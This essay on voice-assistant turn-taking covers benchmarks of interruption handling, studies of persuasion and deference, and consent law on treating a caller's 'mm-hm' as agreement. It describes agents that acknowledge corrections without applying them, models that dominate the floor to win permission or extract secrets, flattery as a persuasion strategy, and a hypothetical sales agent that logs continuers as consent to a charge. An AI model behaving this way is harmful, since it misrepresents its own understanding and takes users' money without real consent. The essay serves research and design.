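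Suppose the bank's assistant is saying, "So I'll cash in the bond today and put the money towards..." when the customer says, "Wait, my husband's name is on that bond too." The assistant stops at once and says, "Got it, thanks for telling me. So I'll cash in the bond today." It seems to have accepted her point, but it hasn't changed its plan. Kathy also went back to what she had been saying, but she hadn't told Dave that she agreed with him.

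*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a voice assistant can fail when a user interrupts it. In "contextual inertia", the assistant acknowledges what the user said but doesn't act on it, for example by recommending a drink with caffeine after the user breaks in to say that they need to avoid it. In "interruption amnesia", it stops doing something it had been doing correctly, such as giving times in two time zones. In "objective displacement", it answers the interruption and never finishes the original request.

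To test for these failures, they had language models write the user's side of each conversation and used synthetic voices cloned from actors. The interruption always came at a set delay after the assistant began speaking and always contained new information. Human reviewers, who didn't know which model they were judging, wrote a checklist for each conversation. A response passed only if it met every item. The table shows the results for 200 conversations per model.

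| Model | Passed | Didn't apply the new information | Forgot an earlier requirement | Dropped the original request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 48.5% | 42 | 39 | 16 |
| GPT-Realtime (August 2025) | 45.0% | 29 | 45 | 35 |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 26.5% | 73 | 53 | 16 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 16.5% | 38 | 65 | 64 |

No model passed half the cases. Across the four models, 182 of the 800 responses (23%) failed to apply the new information. Modi and colleagues say that the assistant often acknowledged the interruption in these cases, but they don't give a figure, so it is unclear how many users would have thought it had conceded.

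The pass rates are also lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only conversations in which an automatic classifier had flagged a failure by one of the models. GPT-Live and Gemini 4 Live are newer than the models tested and may do better.

Modi and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of turn-taking. In 48 conversations, they gave the models the same new information after the assistant had finished speaking instead of interrupting it. Failures fell from 92 to 55, so the timing seems to have caused many of them. Some of the improvement may not be real, though. If conversations were chosen for the benchmark because a model had failed them when interrupted, some of those failures were probably due to chance and would have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. The 55 remaining failures also show that models often mishandle new information even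 when nobody interrupts them.

A voice assistant can be wrong to stop when the user speaks. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 model configurations on 428 interruptions in synthetic conversations about matters such as insurance claims and appointments. In some, the assistant's sentence broke off when the user just said "mm-hm", and the right response was to finish the sentence. OpenAI's GPT models did so 7 to 31 per cent of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 models 62 to 68 per cent, and the newer Gemini 3 models 13 to 32 per cent.

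In a bank call, the assistant might say, "If you cash it in now, you'd lose," hear "mm-hm", and move on to "Before we go on, can I check your date of birth?" The caller meant to encourage the assistant to continue, but she has missed the information she needed about what she would lose. This can happen only if the agent stops speaking when it hears such a signal. Most of the full-duplex models in Dong and colleagues' study kept talking through these signals, but an agent that stops for every sound risks making this mistake.

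Salimi and colleagues also tested what happens when the user resists, for instance by saying they aren't comfortable giving a number over the phone. A good answer in their test is calm and offers another way to proceed. An agent that falls silent and then asks for the number again has yielded the floor without responding to the objection. They found that getting on with the task and recovering well from an interruption were partly separate skills. GPT Realtime 2 was the best at moving the task forward, beating the comparison model 72.8 per cent of the time. But it met all the criteria for a good recovery in only 62.4 per cent of cases, behind several weaker models. The judges worked from text, so the test can't show whether a model sounded as if it was backing down.

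### Two models competing for the floor

If yielding the floor led to other kinds of deference, the party that talked most should also get its way most. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*. They connected three open full-duplex voice models, PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o and Raon-SpeechChat, so that each heard the other's voice directly, and recorded 7,560 one-minute conversations.

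In one task, two models promoted rival products, like salespeople at neighbouring stands. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the floor each one held:

share of the floor = time it spoke alone ÷ time either model spoke alone

Raon's average share of the time when only one model was speaking was 0.75 against MiniCPM-o and 0.62 against PersonaPlex. A model has a share of 0.75 if, for example, it speaks alone for 30 seconds and the other model speaks alone for 10.

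Kim and colleagues then changed the partner's instructions, telling it to give brief, noncommittal answers while Raon tried to get permission for something. Raon's shares were again 0.75 and 0.62. The other models' shares changed a little more, but how much a model talked seemed to depend mainly on the model itself. Whether an interruption succeeded depended largely on the partner, because an interruption succeeds only if the other speaker gives way. If an agent keeps stopping for a caller, that may therefore reflect its settings rather than its assessment of her argument.

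The permission task comes closest to showing whether holding the floor gets results. PersonaPlex asked for permission in only 16 per cent of its conversations but succeeded 54 per cent of the time when it asked, the best rate of the three, so it got permission in about 9 per cent of all its conversations. Raon asked most often and had a lower success rate when it asked, but it got permission more often overall, in 14 per cent of half-minute conversations and 29 per cent of two-minute ones. Holding the floor seems to have given Raon more chances to ask without making its partners more willing to say yes.

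Other tasks gave conflicting results. When two models had to settle on one of two options, most pairs never decided, but Raon prevailed in more than 80 per cent of the decisions it reached with the other two models. When the task was to extract a secret, Raon succeeded least often, at 33 per cent, and PersonaPlex most often, at 46 per cent. Raon also gave away its own secrets most often, apparently because it talked so much.

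These results don't isolate turn-taking, because the three models differ in much more than how much they talk, and three models are too few to show which difference mattered. The models also had nothing at stake. A person whom a pushy caller asks for permission to move her savings may be harder to wear down because she could regret agreeing for years, or she may give in more easily if she is tired and wants the call to end.

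### Whether people believe a voice more than a text

If speech itself made people more willing to accept what a machine tells them, a voice agent could gain more deference than a chatbot even if its turn-taking were perfect. There is little evidence either way. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to try to change people's minds about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". Most participants typed, but 24 could speak their answers and heard the model's replies. The audio group's agreement with the statement moved significantly more than that of a control group who had discussed something unrelated (p = 0.002).

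This result shows that GPT-5 can persuade people through audio. It doesn't show that audio persuades better than text, because the test compared the audio group with the control group. The published totals imply that the control group had only nine people. Participants could also read a transcript as they listened. They exchanged recorded clips of up to 30 seconds, so neither side could interrupt the other.

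Participants in the study also rated their agreement after every message from the model. Moore and colleagues grouped 84 of these records by how the ratings changed over time. Agreement barely changed for 44 people, while the other 40 shifted a good deal early on and then moved part of the way back. Someone who seems to accept a correction immediately may therefore go back on it a few minutes later. An experiment on interrupting agents could easily overstate the effect of an interruption if it asked people what they believed straight afterwards.

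In a larger randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or in one of two voice modes. But they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Someone can grow attached to a voice without believing what it tells them, so the trial can't settle whether voice makes people defer more. The spoken conversations in Frantzi and colleagues' study did change opinions, but the control group had no conversation, so it's unclear what the voice or the interruptions added.

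### Following advice in text

Text experiments at least show how much people defer to a machine that has no voice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people hard two-choice questions about physics, probability and other subjects. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that argued for one of the answers, and they could change their own answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The fifth conversation tested how much they had come to trust it.

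When people learned the right answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. Jones and colleagues don't think the always-wrong assistant was really more persuasive, but people clearly hadn't noticed that it was wrong.

An earlier group of students had got only 47 per cent of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to weigh against a confident argument. A bank customer may be in the same position. She won't find out during the call whether the assistant was right about the penalty, and by the time the money reaches her account it will be too late to change her mind.

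A conversation with the assistant was much more persuasive than a hint that gave only its answer. In conversation the assistant also gave reasons and replied to doubts, so the difference doesn't show that turn-taking matters. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, so some of the deference people show to a voice agent may come from sycophancy that would work just as well in writing.

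In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured belief and action separately. They asked 407 people to decide about flood defences for an invented city. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved this budget and how confident they were in the experts' assessment. They then chatted by text with an assistant that argued against the experts, and answered both questions again.

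Some participants had a neutral assistant and others a warm one, which praised their questions and used emojis. For some, the assistant also tailored its explanations to their job or hobbies. The neutral assistant that didn't tailor its explanations lowered confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, as did tailoring alone, though combining them restored some of the lost persuasiveness. These results suggest that a friendly manner doesn't always bring deference. However, emojis and "Great question" are very different from a quiet "mm-hm", and people may see through them more easily.

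In all four groups, most of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The assistant's style made no detectable difference to these decisions, although it did affect how far people accepted the assistant's case. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. That may go too far, since everyone heard the assistant last and nobody heard the same counterarguments from a person. People may have been responding to the most recent arguments.

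Neither text experiment can show what an interruption does, because nobody in a written chat can be cut off mid-sentence. Researchers could test this by having an agent give the same correction in the same voice, either halfway through the caller's explanation or just after it. They would record how soon she stopped talking, what she believed the penalty was a few minutes later, and what she did with the bond.

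They would also need to know what she had been about to say. If the assistant cuts in before she can mention that the car loan charges 20 per cent interest, it may advise her to keep the bond when she would do better to cash it in. She might follow that advice without feeling dominated, because nobody has told her that the assistant left the loan out of its sums.

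## When a user's "mm-hm" is taken as consent

A voice agent also has to interpret the user's signals. If it mistakes an "mm-hm" for a yes and immediately moves money or starts a contract, the user may end up paying for something they never agreed to.

Models such as GPT-Live now work over the telephone. Suppose a company that sells identity-theft monitoring has a voice agent call a customer whose card details are already on file. The agent reads out the terms, and the company's system logs each reply.

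| What the agent reads out | What the customer says | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| "The first month is free," | "Mm-hm." | Trial accepted |
| "then it's $15 a month," | "Mm-hm." | Price accepted |
| "which we'd take from the card you have with us," | "Mm-hm." | Payment accepted |
| "and you can cancel at any time." | "Okay." | Contract accepted |

The agent says "Great, you're all set", and she hangs up thinking somebody will send her the details. Two months later she finds a charge of $15. The agent never asked whether she wanted the subscription. She was listening politely, and each "mm-hm" was probably only a continuer.

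### What consent requires

Consent is permission for a particular act, such as charging $15 a month to this card. The person must know enough about the act to decide, be free to refuse, and express the decision in a way the other party can tell apart from mere listening. The table shows whether four replies the customer might give after hearing the price meet these conditions.

| Reply | A particular act | Adequate information | Freedom to refuse | Recognisable expression |
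|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mm-hm" | None, unless it answers a question | She probably heard the price | Unknown | Rarely |
| "Okay" | Perhaps the price, perhaps the whole plan | She claims to have taken it in | She may just want to end the call | Sometimes, depending on tone |
| Silence | None | She may not have heard | She may have had no chance to speak | No |
| "Yeah, but..." | She accepts one point and holds back on another | She has a question or an objection | She felt able to object | Not until someone has dealt with the "but" |

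Neither these replies nor a firm "yes" can show that she was well informed or free to refuse, because that depends on what the agent told her and how it treated her. If the agent didn't tell her that the price doubles after a year, she hasn't consented to the higher price.

"Mm-hm" is sometimes enough for consent. If the agent asks, "Shall I charge $15 a month to the card ending 4417, starting on 1 March?", and she says "mm-hm", most people would hear a yes. But the sales agent asked no question, and it logged her four responses to information as decisions.

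### When a doctor hears "mm hm"

A doctor recommending a treatment needs an answer, much as a seller does, and tends not to accept "mm hm" as one. Stivers (2005), in *Parent Resistance to Physicians' Treatment Recommendations*, analysed American children's appointments for coughs, colds and similar infections, mainly using 360 recorded visits to 14 paediatricians. When the doctor gave a diagnosis, parents often said "mm" or nothing, and the doctor went on. When the doctor recommended a treatment, parents normally accepted it with a reply such as "okay", "alright" or "let's do that". If a parent said only "mm hm", or nothing, the doctor typically kept trying to get the parent to accept it.

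In one visit, the doctor tells a mother that her son is recovering and will probably need another week to get rid of his cough. The mother says a quiet "mm hm". The doctor recommends plenty of fluids, explains why the boy had been dizzy, recommends fluids again, and adds that she may need to see him if his fever returns. The mother only then says she is worried because another boy with the same illness developed an infection and ended up on antibiotics. She wants to know how to prevent that. A system that logged her "mm hm" as acceptance would have got her position wrong, because she went on to object.

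Stivers also cites a study by Heritage and Sefi of nurses visiting first-time mothers. They found that mothers who answered advice with "mm hm" or "yeah" had not committed to following it, and that some later resisted more openly.

Stivers gives no frequencies, so we can't tell from her study how often an "mm hm" hides an objection. She also acknowledges that a doctor who adds an explanation may be informing the parent as well as seeking agreement. And doctors don't always get an answer. One kept asking "okay?" while giving a mother a long list of instructions about gargling and soft food, got a single "yeah", and turned to the child's test result. But these doctors at least behaved as if something was missing. A seller has less reason to, because treating an "mm hm" as acceptance brings in a sale.

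The customer's final "okay" may be better evidence of consent than her "mm-hm"s, depending on its pitch. Stivers suggests that an "okay" with a final fall in pitch accepts a recommendation, while one with a level pitch may only acknowledge it, though she says this needs more research. A written log would show "okay" either way.

### Refusing without saying "no"

A company that argues the customer could have said no is relying on a standard that Kitzinger and Frith (1999) reject in *Just Say No?*, in a setting where much more is at stake. Many programmes to prevent date rape taught young women to refuse sex with a plain, unexplained "no", but Kitzinger and Frith object that people seldom refuse anything that way. People normally give a reason, and they may refuse with a silence, a compliment or even a weak acceptance. In one joke in the article, somebody turns down an invitation by first saying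 they would love to come, which sounds like a yes, and then that they are staying at home to work on a cottage cheese sculpture.

Kitzinger and Frith held focus groups with 58 female school and university students, many of whom described how hard it was to say no. Kitzinger and Frith think these women were following the normal rules for refusing, which they understood well, and did not simply lack confidence, as is often suggested. They conclude that a woman shouldn't have to say "no" for others to understand that she is refusing, and that insisting on the word makes other refusals seem open to doubt. They think men who claim not to have understood an ordinary refusal are making excuses.

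The earlier evidence came from women, so O'Byrne (2006) analysed two focus groups of young men and reported that they understood refusals in the same way. Two groups is a small sample, and people may show more understanding of refusals when discussing them in a group than when responding to them in private.

A voice model might miss a hesitation that a person would notice but pretend to miss, so it is less safe for the model to treat the lack of a "no" as permission. If the customer had said "That sounds good, I'd have to talk to my husband", a person would probably have understood that she wasn't buying today. A system that searched for "no" or for approval would have found only "sounds good".

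### Saying "yes" without agreeing

A system can also recognize a "yes" correctly when the user has not consented. Eades (2016), in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use*, describes what linguists call gratuitous concurrence, which is saying yes to a question whether or not the speaker agrees with it or even understands it. Since the mid-1800s, observers have reported that Aboriginal people have a strong tendency to do this in interviews, and Eades writes that it makes many of them suggestible when police officers or lawyers question them.

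This kind of agreement depends partly on the situation. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Examination of witnesses* notes that it often occurs when somebody in authority asks many yes-or-no questions. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Common difficulties facing Aboriginal witnesses* explains it as a way to placate the questioner. In a scripted sales call, an official-sounding voice similarly asks one closed question after another, so customers who aren't Aboriginal probably also say yes sometimes just to get through the call.

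Silence can also be misread. Eades writes that in many Western societies, a pause of more than about a second in an interview suggests that the person has nothing to say or is making something up. In much Aboriginal conversation, silence is positive and productive. An agent that waits one second after "Any questions?" and then moves on may cut off a customer who is still thinking about the price.

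Developers couldn't solve this by having the agent guess a caller's background from their accent. Eades stresses that people's ways of communicating depend mostly on their experience as members of social groups, and she criticises courts that relied on factors such as urban residence to decide whether Aboriginality mattered. The agent would need evidence beyond a string of yeses that this particular caller had understood.

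### What "okay" means to an assistant

Vtyurina and Fourney (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Conversational Cues in Guided Task Support*, provide early evidence of how people use words like "mm-hm" with a machine. They asked ten people to make a spice rub with help from a voice assistant. The assistant was really a person in another room who chose answers from a list for a synthetic voice to read, though no participant reported suspecting this.

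The researchers counted 60 short positive replies such as "okay", "yup" and "alright". In 15 of these, people were asking for the next step or ingredient. In 32 they were acknowledging what the assistant had told them, and in 13 they were talking to themselves to keep an instruction in mind. An assistant that moved on after every such reply would have been wrong three times out of four.

As the assistant listed ingredients, one woman replied "okay", "okie-doke" and "sounds good", then asked it to repeat "that". It repeated only the last ingredient, so she had to explain that she meant all of them. If the ingredients had been contract terms, a log would have shown her approving each one just before she asked to hear them all again.

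The study observed ten people making a spice rub, so it can't show how often an "okay" on a sales call means yes. It does show that the words alone are a poor guide to what a user means. Vtyurina and Fourney point out that many of these replies look the same in a transcript, so an assistant that transcribes speech before working out what the user wants may be unable to tell them apart. Even if a newer model takes tone into account, a written log doesn't record it, so if the company keeps nothing else, nobody can later check what the customer meant.

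### Sorting short sounds

A full-duplex agent has a fraction of a second to decide whether a short sound is a backchannel, an answer or the start of an interruption. It should keep talking through a backchannel, act on an answer and stop for an interruption.

"Uh-huh" and "uh-uh" have opposite meanings but sound very similar. They differ mainly in the middle, where "uh-huh" has a puff of breath and "uh-uh" has a catch in the throat. Their melody usually differs too, but a noisy line can mask both differences. When Züfle and colleagues evaluated F-Actor, they found that software sometimes failed to transcribe such short sounds at all. Their best detector correctly classified 79.4 per cent of backchannels and 79.2 per cent of interruptions, even though it could examine whole recorded conversations.

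"Yeah, but" is also difficult because it starts with agreement. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says "You are right" while the assistant is talking. This is a backchannel if the user then stops, but the beginning of an interruption if the user continues with "but the project schedule is tight". For the first half-second or so, the backchannel and the interruption may sound the same. An agent that acts as soon as it hears agreement could start a subscription before the customer reaches the "but".

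The available error rates measure different things, and none measures how often a system mistakes a backchannel for consent. In tests, *DiffuPlex* and the model it was built on usually resumed what they had been saying after a user's backchannel, but gave a new response in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. Zhang and colleagues' model handled 98.3 per cent of user backchannels correctly on their own benchmark, compared with 40 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and at most 13 per cent for GPT-Realtime-1.5. That gap is hard to interpret because their paper describes the scoring rule for the Gemini and GPT models inconsistently. Google and OpenAI have also released newer models since.

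Even rare errors can add up over a call. Suppose an agent mistakes 1 per cent of "go on" signals for a yes, and that each mistake is independent. If a customer says "mm-hm" four times to mean "go on", the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. In 10,000 such calls, the agent would record a yes that the customer never gave in roughly 390.

A delay on the line can also make a user's "mm-hm" seem to answer the wrong sentence. The table uses made-up times, with a delay of 0.3 seconds in each direction.

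| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 seconds | The agent finishes "and you can cancel at any time" |
| 0.2 seconds | The agent begins "Shall I set that up?" |
| 0.3 seconds | The customer hears the end of the first sentence |
| 0.5 seconds | She says "mm-hm" |
| 0.8 seconds | Her "mm-hm" reaches the agent |
| 0.9 seconds | The agent finishes its question |

The user says "mm-hm" as soon as the question starts to reach her, before she can have understood it. But the agent receives the sound just as its question ends, which is when people often begin to answer. If it immediately says "Great", she may not realise that it has taken her "mm-hm" as consent.

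### From a sound to a stored decision

An agent can handle a conversation smoothly and still store the wrong information. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexLedger*, tested what five full-duplex models remembered after conversations that included backchannels, pauses, interruptions and remarks to other people. In their benchmark, a user's backchannel should neither stop the assistant nor enter its memory. One question in each conversation checked whether the model had taken on a detail it should have ignored, and the models did so between 14 and 80 per cent of the time. These figures cover all four kinds of conversation, not only those with backchannels, and the speech was synthetic. They still suggest that it would be risky to rely on a voice model's memory to establish what a customer has agreed to.

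Li and colleagues then built a separate module that decides what to store. It treats each candidate fact as a proposal and calculates a score:

g = p(addressed to the assistant) × p(complete) × [p(new fact) + p(update)] × c

Here p is a probability and c is the module's confidence. The module stores the fact if g is at least 0.35. It rejects the proposal if the remark seems incomplete or meant for somebody else, and marks the proposal as uncertain if the case is unclear. Rejected and uncertain proposals cannot influence later answers.

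Suppose that on the sales call the module gives the customer's "mm-hm" values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8. Their product is about 0.04, so the module stores nothing. "Yes, charge my card from March" might get 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, with a product of about 0.73, so the module would store it.

In a trial on 40 conversations, the module stored nothing it shouldn't have, but it missed about 45 per cent of what it should have stored. For consent, missing a yes is better than recording a false one, because a missed yes only requires one more question, while a false yes costs the customer money. The whole system improved less than this suggests. On 219 other conversations, the share in which it stored the wrong detail fell only from 13.7 to 11.4 per cent.

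The module records which remark led to each entry, so an investigator could trace a disputed charge to a particular "mm-hm". But the score doesn't reflect whether the customer knew the price or felt able to refuse, so a frightened caller who says a complete, clear "yes" would score very highly.

Some designs let an agent act without pausing the conversation. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a user can say "play some Beatles songs" while the assistant is talking about something else, and the assistant starts the music and continues what it was saying. The researchers call this a "backchannel-triggered" action, although the user has made an explicit request. The design is convenient for music because the user hears the result at once. If the system misheard a user and made a purchase, the user might not notice until the bill arrived.

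### What the law requires

European Union law on personal data sets conditions for consent much like the four above. They would apply if, for example, the sales agent relied on the customer's consent to use a recording of her voice for training. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". Recital 32, which explains the definition, allows oral statements but excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. Under Article 7, the company must be able to demonstrate that the person consented.

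The regulation doesn't mention "mm-hm". A company could argue that an "mm-hm" in reply to a direct question is a clear affirmative action. Its argument would be much weaker for an "mm-hm" in the middle of the agent's sentence, where the sound normally means something else and is hard to call unambiguous.

Whether the customer has bought a subscription is a separate matter of contract and consumer law. For contracts made by telephone, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets each member state require the seller to confirm the offer. In countries that have adopted this rule, even a clear "yes" during the call doesn't bind the consumer until they sign the offer or send written consent.

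In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids the sellers it covers from charging a customer without "express informed consent". Under the commission's guidance, neither silence nor an ambiguous response counts as consent. The rule is stricter when the seller already has the customer's account details and offers a free trial that turns into a paid subscription, as in the call above. The seller must then obtain at least the last four digits of the account number from the customer, get her express agreement to be charged on that account, and record the whole call. The agent in the example obtained neither the digits nor her express agreement, so the four entries marked "accepted" would not satisfy the rule.

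American rules on AI callers have mainly addressed consent to be called. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers who use them generally need the prior express consent of the person they are calling. That consent doesn't authorise a charge. No reported case up to December 2026 seems to have depended on an AI agent taking a customer's "mm-hm" as consent.

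### An Australian case about saying yes

The closest precedent involves human sales agents. In *ASIC v Select AFSL (No 2)* (2022), a case brought by the financial regulator, ASIC, the Federal Court of Australia considered how a group of companies had sold life, funeral and accident insurance to 14 people by telephone. According to ASIC's *Court finds Select AFSL and its agents acted unconscionably*, ten of the customers lived in remote communities, and some didn't fully understand the products or even know they had bought insurance.

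Across the recordings, the agents spoke fast, used complex language and asked leading questions designed to get a yes. Some customers said little beyond details such as their bank account. The companies also admitted that an agent had claimed two people said they were "really happy" with a quote, when neither had said so.

Eades gave expert evidence, and ASIC relied on gratuitous concurrence to argue that the court should give no weight to certain customers' yeses. Justice Abraham took a narrower view. She wrote that in some of the calls any reasonable person would have known the customer did not understand, whether or not the agent had heard of gratuitous concurrence, and that some of the affirmative answers did not reflect agreement to the offer. Eades's University of New England staff profile describes the case as the first in civil law to recognise gratuitous concurrence.

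The companies argued that customers could have hung up. The judge accepted that this was relevant, but held that its weight depended on what happened in each call. The court found that the companies had coerced four of the customers through tactics such as rushing them and ignoring repeated objections.

The agents had also failed to inform customers properly. The law required them to give customers a disclosure statement before a sale, and they played a short recording of it over the phone. The companies' own legal advice was that customers had to agree to this, but the agents did not ask these customers. Afterwards they asked whether the customers had received the statement, not whether they had understood it, so even a truthful "yes" was weak evidence of consent.

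The court imposed penalties totalling A$13.6 million on the companies and their managing director (ASIC, *Select AFSL, related companies and managing director penalised a combined $13.6 million*).

Much of the case concerned what the sales agents knew, or ought to have known, about the people they were calling. It is unclear how a court would apply that test to a voice model, but a company that uses one can record every call and listen to a sample, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known how its customers' "mm-hm"s sounded. Select rewarded its best sellers with a Vespa scooter and trips to Las Vegas and Hawaii. A company that tunes its voice agent to complete as many sales as possible could produce the same haste.

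## Design norms for listening signals and how to test them

A company that wants its voice agent to listen honestly will find plenty of advice on how often the agent should say "mm-hm" and much less on what the sound should commit it to. The evidence so far suggests six norms:

1. While the user is making a claim that could be wrong, use continuers such as "mm-hm", and keep "right" and "exactly" for things the system has grounds to accept.
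2. Signal understanding only when the system has processed what the user said, and show it with a paraphrase where a mistake would matter.
3. When a correction is coming, mark the doubt early, for example with "hm, wait".
4. Interrupt when waiting could put somebody in danger.
5. Get an explicit, specific yes before any act with serious consequences.
6. Let users reduce the backchannels or switch them off.

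Nobody seems to have tested these norms together in a working product, and each of them costs something.

### Keeping "right" for what the system can accept

"Mm-hm" rarely expresses agreement, so an agent that sticks to it can encourage a caller without seeming to confirm what she says.

One sample prompt in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a guide for developers, comes close to this norm. It sets up a fractions tutor that listens mostly in silence, gives an occasional quiet "mm-hm", and keeps its signals "neutral about whether the answer is correct". Suppose a pupil says that a half plus a third makes two fifths, because you add the tops and then the bottoms. A tutor that says "right" after "you add the tops" has endorsed the mistake while the pupil is still making it. But even if the tutor only ever says "mm-hm", an attentive pupil will soon work out that silence means a mistake if the tutor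 responds after correct steps and goes quiet after wrong ones.

By contrast, the guide's sample prompt for a fitness coach calls for eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute, including "there you go" and "that's it", and tells the coach to hold back any corrections until the caller invites a response. That is 16 to 24 reactions a minute, roughly two to three times the rate of the avatar that some of Gedeus and colleagues' participants found intrusive. Most of what people say about a workout concerns their own effort, so approval usually does no harm. But if the caller says "I got chest pain on the last hill, so I just pushed through it", a cheerful "that's it" could be dangerous.

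Restraint makes an agent sound somewhat less warm. A caller who tells a story with feeling may find a row of "mm-hm"s cold, like the woman who acted out hailing a taxi on the radio. The agent can still react to feelings, and to things the user is in the best position to know. For example, it can say "oh no" when somebody says they have lost their job, because that doesn't settle any disputed fact.

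Continuers are a good default because the model then doesn't have to recognise a doubtful claim in a fraction of a second, before the user has finished making it. A model that could do that reliably could probably check the claim as well. This default looks technically possible, since Züfle and colleagues restricted their model's backchannels to wordings from the training data, and a similar restriction could leave out "right" and "exactly". The agent would then withhold agreement from some true claims, but it could still agree in a full sentence when its turn came.

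### Showing what the system has understood

"I see" and "got it" imply more understanding than "mm-hm" does, yet the Alexa app said "I see" without having understood anything. OpenAI advises developers to adjust backchannels separately from acknowledgements such as "Got it" at the start of an answer, so a developer could allow frequent backchannels but few acknowledgements. OpenAI also warns that the model may say "I'm checking that" before the check has begun, and tells developers to have the voice model wait for a result before stating a price or confirming a booking. Developers could likewise allow "got it" only once the system has passed the request on.

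A paraphrase is better evidence, and people do something similar to check their understanding when they are likely to mishear. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (Weinberg, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with four people who use speech devices, such as a tablet that speaks what they type. Two could also talk, though their speech was hard to follow, and their conversation partners kept repeating their last few words as a question. When one man explained his plans, his partner asked "go back to college?" and he answered "Yeah, yeah". The question checked the words without approving the plan. Another partner said "Oh, college poetry nice", which checked the words and also expressed approval.

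The bank's assistant should distinguish checking what a customer said from confirming that it is true, because repeating a false figure can sound like confirming it. If a customer wrongly expects to lose three months' interest, the reply "So you'd lose three months' interest" could mislead her. The assistant could instead say "You're expecting to lose three months' interest, so let me check that", which makes clear that the figure came from her.

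Paraphrasing everything would make calls tedious. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word paraphrase takes six seconds, and ten of them add a minute to the call. It makes sense to save paraphrases for amounts, dates, names and intentions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

Paraphrasing might also lead a user to trust the agent's advice more than she should. People rated Tran and colleagues' robot much more attentive when it paraphrased them, but a language model can restate a plan fluently without having judged whether the plan is any good. Still, unlike "I see", a wrong paraphrase gives the user a chance to notice the agent's mistake.

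### Marking doubt before the correction

When the man who planned to stop his blood thinner said "so the clot must have gone", the agent said "right". If it had said "hm, wait" instead, he would have known that a problem was coming and had a reason to stay on the line. People often signal a coming problem to each other with queries such as "You paid how much?"

An agent that expresses doubt easily will often be wrong to do so, however, because most of what people say is true. Suppose it hears 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. It responds with "hm, wait" to 80 per cent of the false claims and 5 per cent of the true ones. That makes 40 justified doubts and about 48 unjustified ones. Users would soon learn to talk over them. If the developer made the agent more cautious about expressing doubt, it would question fewer true claims but also miss more false ones.

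Timing is also a problem. When a second model has to look up the bond's terms, the caller may have moved on before the voice model has any reason for doubt. A developer might add a thoughtful "hm" for effect, but that would be as misleading as an artificial pause. "Let me check that" is more honest, provided a check is under way.

An agent that expresses doubt should then act on it. Dong and colleagues give the example of asking a relevant follow-up question after an uncertain backchannel. If the agent says "hm" to the bank customer's figure and then "Great, shall I go ahead?", the "hm" no longer works as a warning.

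### Interrupting for safety

Dong and colleagues include safety-related interruptions at home and in the car in their benchmark. Suppose a man tells his kitchen speaker that the descaler isn't removing a stain, so he's pouring in some bleach. Many descalers are acidic, and mixing acid with bleach releases chlorine gas. An agent that waits for him to finish speaking may warn him too late.

Some of these interruptions will be unnecessary. He might have been about to say "but then I read the label". Irritating him for a moment is justified when the alternative is chlorine gas. Interruptions are harder on people who speak slowly or pause a lot, since a badly tuned agent may cut them off repeatedly.

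Some people will also think that a machine should not override an adult. OpenAI addresses a version of this worry in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October 2026 version saying that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The passage also encourages the model to raise consequences the person has overlooked, while leaving the decision to them. "Stop, that gives off chlorine gas" fits this approach because it tells the man a fact, and he can still ask questions or ignore it.

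A safety warning is appropriate only if the agent then lets the user speak. OpenAI warns that developers can instruct GPT-Live to yield when a user interrupts but can't control precisely when it stops talking. The warning should therefore be short enough that it does little harm if the agent finishes it while the user is talking.

### Asking for a specific yes

In the identity-theft sales call, the agent would have needed to ask one more question, such as "Shall I charge $15 a month to the card ending 4417, starting on 1 March?" Consent law and some developer guidance already support this approach. Google's conversation design guidelines for its older Assistant recommended explicit confirmation before actions that are hard to undo, such as completing a transaction. One of OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-Live tells the model that a brief "mm-hmm" from the user means "keep going".

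OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the developer's application, not the voice model. This is sensible, but it protects the customer only if the application does more than accept the voice model's report that she agreed. For example, the application could reject any reply that began before she could have heard the end of the question. This check would have rejected the "mm-hm" that looked like an answer only because of a delay on the line.

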